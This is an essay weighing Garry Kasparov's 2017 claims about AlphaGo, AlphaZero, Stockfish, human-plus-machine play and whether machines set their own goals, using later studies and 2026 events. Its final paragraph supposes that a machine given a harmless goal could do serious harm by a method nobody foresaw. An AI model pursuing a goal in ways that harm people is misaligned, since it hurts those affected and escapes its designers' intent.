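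Kasparov agreed with Hassabis that it was a "big question" whether machines could do things that people do without knowing how they do them. He still thought a machine needed something to start from, "at least the rules of the game". By December he described the limit differently, telling Business Insider that machines will do better at anything "quantifiable". That description fits a learning system better than his May rule. Nobody had to specify how AlphaGo should judge a Go position, but it could not have learned from self-play without a way to determine who had won.

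## Which of Kasparov's claims have held up?

Kasparov's claim that machines need people to give them rules and a goal has held up best. His forecast that people couldn't imitate AlphaGo was mostly wrong. His claim that people working with machines beat machines alone is out of date in chess, though he half expected that. His comparison of chess programs with AlphaGo is hard to test. All four claims date from 2017.

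### Imitating AlphaGo

On 31 May 2017, after discussing AlphaGo's unusual moves, Kasparov told O'Neill it was "likely that humans won't be able to imitate these new strategies", because they depended on what only a machine can do. But in 2010 he had written of chess that "humans today are starting to play more like computers". And in 2017 Go professionals were already copying AlphaGo's early corner invasions, which teachers had long discouraged.

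The best test is a study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, published in PNAS in 2023. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move the program rated highest. If those chances were 47% and 50%, for example, the player's move was three percentage points worse. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

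The quality of professional moves had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried in the same position before, and these were more likely to be good than earlier novelties. The study can't prove that the programs caused the change, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. It uses a program to rate the moves, which would be a weakness in some studies but is useful here because the question is whether people came to play more like machines.

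Some of this must be memorised openings, and copying a move is easier than understanding it. Kasparov made that complaint about chess in his 2017 conversation with Hassabis, which ChessBase (2017) partly transcribed. When he asked young players why a move was wrong, they answered, "Because the machine said so." Nine years later, the grandmaster Markoš (2026) wrote in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno* that chess players hardly look for answers themselves any more. In the South Korean newspaper column *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, 정 (2026) considers the change in how top Go players study more important than any change in who is number one.

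The column was about a match that shows how far this study has brought them. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the South Korean who is ranked first in the world, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, an open-source learning system and one of the strongest Go programs. He won 2–1 with a handicap. He started each game with two extra stones on the board, a lead of about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. He had five hours for his moves, plus overtime of 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

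Even so, Shin lost the first game, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4½ points, though he briefly thought he was losing in the middle game, and the third by 11½. Most people in Go had expected him to do worse. KataGo had won overwhelmingly when it gave other professionals the same handicap, according to the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, cited in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

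Shin won by keeping the games simple. In the second he chose a long corner sequence that used up much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided fights and took solid territory. 羊城晚报 explains that when a program starts a fight, or ignores a weak-looking group of its own stones, a human opponent has to assume the program has already calculated the consequences.

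This is probably the part of Kasparov's forecast that has held up. Professionals can learn a machine's openings at home, but they can't calculate a complicated fight at its level during a game. Shin's caution is only modest evidence for this, because a player who starts 17 points ahead has good reason to avoid fights against any opponent.

### Chess engines and AlphaGo

In the same conversation with Hassabis, soon after AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie in May 2017, Kasparov said he thought chess engines were "relatively stronger than AlphaGo, in absolute ratings". Hassabis suggested testing this by teaching AlphaGo to play chess, and Kasparov said it would be interesting to see "how soon AlphaGo can crush the strongest chess engines".

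About six months later, on 5 December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, shogi and Go separately, using the same method and no human games. In chess, it started from the rules, trained entirely by self-play and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, after four hours. ChessBase gave four hours as the answer to Kasparov's question, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games, so an ordinary computer would have needed far longer.

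After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to the conditions. Both sides had a fixed minute for every move, although Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into determining when it should spend longer on a move. DeepMind had also used a year-old version of Stockfish and given it too little memory for the number of processors it ran on.

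DeepMind answered most of this with a longer match, reported in Science in December 2018. Each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had much more memory than before and a database of solved endgames. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839.

The Elo system, which chess uses for ratings, gives a way to compare the two results. A player rated D points below an opponent should score, on average,

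1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game

Stockfish scored 36 points out of 100 in the first match, a deficit of about 100 rating points, and 425½ out of 1,000 in the second, a deficit of about 52. So the objections were fair, and the conditions of the first match may account for roughly half of AlphaZero's original margin, but AlphaZero was still the stronger player.

Kasparov responded in the same issue of Science with an editorial, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*. He had expected machines to approach perfection through dry manoeuvring, and was delighted that AlphaZero preferred active pieces to extra material, a dynamic style "much like my own". He argued that ordinary programs reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers, but AlphaZero had taught itself, so its style "reflects the truth". That goes too far, since a program that still lost six games can't have found the truth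 about chess. He also wrote that people could all learn from the knowledge AlphaZero generated. Eighteen months earlier, he had been much less hopeful about imitating AlphaGo.

AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish is good evidence that learning can beat hand-crafting in chess. People had written Stockfish's evaluation function and tuned it over years of testing. AlphaZero learned its own and won while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. But the programs also used different kinds of search and different hardware, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

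Stockfish's later development is a cleaner test. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, kept the program's fast conventional search, and got a much stronger engine. They later removed the hand-written evaluation. Some modern engines are based on AlphaZero, but Stockfish took only the general idea of a learned evaluation, and its search still resembles Deep Blue's. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe all modern chess engines as based on AlphaZero.

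Neither Elo ratings nor AlphaZero's win over Stockfish settles whether chess engines were "relatively stronger" than AlphaGo in May 2017. Elo ratings describe results within one group of players, so a rating of 3,400 in chess can't be compared with the same rating in Go. AlphaZero's win showed that a program could play chess better than Stockfish, but it didn't show how Stockfish compared with a program for a different game.

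Perhaps Kasparov meant that chess engines were closer to perfect play than AlphaGo was. He told Hassabis that Magnus Carlsen, playing White on a good day, could probably still draw against the best engine, and in chess even a much stronger player often can't force a win. If that is what he meant, he may well have been right. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, had won 100–0 against the version that played Lee, so that version was far from perfect.

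Kasparov drew a similar conclusion the next month, in an interview that Edwards (2017) published at the end of December in *Machines reach the level that is impossible for humans to compete*. He said AlphaGo Zero's success showed "how miserable the human knowledge of the game Go is". He guessed that the best Go players knew about as much of their game as the best chess players had known of theirs 200 years earlier. He barely knew Go, but the improvement in professional play after 2016 suggests that there was a good deal left to learn.

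### Human plus machine

Kasparov has long argued that people should work with machines instead of competing against them. In his conversation with Hassabis, he said that a human plus a machine "will beat a super-computer quite handily", a version of this idea that he called Kasparov's Law. But on 31 May 2017, within days of that conversation, he told O'Neill that for nearly any discrete task, including chess, "machines will inevitably outstrip even human-plus-machine".

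The two statements are compatible if the pair was winning in 2017 and would lose later. Kasparov didn't explain them that way, and "law" is an odd word for something that would stop being true.

The law came from experiments in chess. In June 1998 Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each player could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. In his 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov explained that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

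The result that most impressed Kasparov came in 2005, in an online "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of players and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary ones. They were good at choosing positions for the engines to examine and comparing the results. He concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer on its own and strong players with a worse process.

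The freestyle result supported Kasparov's Law at the time, because engines in 2005 had blind spots that a person could learn to recognise. A human partner helps only by overruling the engine, or directing its search, in the right positions. If the engine's preferred move is wrong once in 20 moves and the person can usually tell when, the pair will be stronger than the engine alone. But if it is wrong only once in 500 moves, most of the person's corrections will be mistakes unless the person is extremely selective.

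Engines have since become so strong that there is little left to correct. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts them at about 3,600 Elo. By the rating formula, a player rated 2,840, about Carlsen's level, would score a little over one point in 100 games against such an engine. This is only a rough guide, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other. Friedel also reports one expert's estimate that the world champion, given unlimited time, could hope for one draw in ten games.

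These figures don't refute the law directly, because a player can be much weaker than an engine and still be a useful partner, as Cramton and Stephen were. Correspondence chess is a closer test. Players are allowed to use engines and have days for each move, and at the top level nearly every game is now a draw. If human guidance still added much, the best guides should be winning more often. But both sides have engines, so this isn't quite a match between a human with an engine and an engine alone.

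By 2017, Kasparov already saw a much smaller role for humans. He told Hassabis that the best partner for a machine was "a good operator" rather than a strong player. The operator would guide the machine and not use it to back up their own ideas, so people would supply the process but very little of the chess.

Outside chess the evidence is mixed. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on the person's results when the person was better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI's when the AI was better. Kasparov's prediction in *New Scientist* therefore looks sounder than his law, at least for narrow tasks where machines are already ahead.

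### Rules and goals

In the interview with Edwards, recorded in November 2017, Kasparov attributed AlphaGo's success to the rules and goal that people had given it. He said the goal would be enough, even if it was "the only piece of information" a machine had. But he saw very little chance that machines would form an intent of their own in the foreseeable future. He said they can ask questions, "but they don't know what questions are relevant".

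Kasparov (2017) had gone further in Fortune that September, writing that thinking up new directions for artificial intelligence to explore could "never be done by a machine".

By 2026 machines had gone far beyond games. In September, Mukunda (2026) wrote in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, always stays smooth or can break down. Mathematicians had been unable to solve it since the 1930s.

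People had set that goal. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, put the problem on its list of million-dollar prize problems and stated precisely what would count as a solution. This fits Kasparov's claim well. Mathematics also has strict rules and a clear test of success, so it is closer to Go than to most of life.

The result is harder to reconcile with his remark about relevant questions. Solving a problem like this requires deciding which smaller questions are worth asking, and the models must have made many of those decisions during the 88 hours. Kasparov's claim still holds for choosing the main problem, but he was too dismissive of what machines could do once they had one.

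Medicine is a less clear-cut case. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (17 September 2026), Kasparov cites personalised cancer vaccines designed with AI, which had passed a late-stage clinical trial the month before. Software compares each patient's tumour with healthy tissue and chooses which mutations the immune system should learn to attack. But the developers decided to treat cancer, and they and the regulators decided what the trial had to show.

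Both examples support the claim that people have been supplying the goals, but they can't show that machines will never choose worthwhile goals themselves, because nobody asked the machines to choose any. Kasparov's claim in Fortune that they "never" will is still a prediction, and the weaker version he gave Edwards two months later is easier to defend.

### Brute force in 2026

In *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov set out his view that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. The journalist Damir Marusic asked him in a Washington Post interview whether recent progress had changed that view. Kasparov replied that, on the contrary, the past six months had increasingly made him feel that he had been right, according to the Greek translation that Skai.gr published on 1 July 2026, *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*.

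Kasparov attributed the progress to computing power, saying, "Brute computing force is ruling the world of AI." This seems to back away from his 2017 view, when he contrasted Deep Blue's brute force with AlphaGo's learning, though he allowed that AlphaGo still used some of both.

The change is smaller than it looks, because Kasparov was using "brute force" in a different sense. Deep Blue used its computing power to search through positions during a game. AlphaZero searched far fewer positions, but it had first played millions of training games on 5,000 processors. Training today's language models also takes enormous amounts of computation. Learning still relies on computing power but makes better use of it, which Kasparov left out of his contrast in 2017.

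Kasparov doesn't think computing power is enough. According to Skai.gr, he said that he had no final answer to what intelligence is, and that those who prophesy superintelligence don't have one either. He also repeated Moravec's paradox, giving walking, recognising a face and picking up an object as examples of tasks that are hard for machines. Face recognition is a poor example in 2026, because ordinary phones use it to unlock.

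Kasparov also said in the interview that "the danger comes from humans", who "still have a monopoly on evil", and that the machine only amplifies good or bad. This follows from his view that machines don't have goals of their own. In 2017 he was already worried about dictators and criminals using new technology, and in his September 2026 essay he warns that authoritarian regimes will keep developing AI even if free societies stop. He also complains in the essay that predictions of AI ending the world are "light on specifics".

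But even if people set every goal, bad intentions aren't the only danger, because a machine can do serious harm while pursuing a harmless goal by a method nobody foresaw. AlphaGo's designers gave it the goal of winning at Go, but they didn't foresee that it would play move 37.
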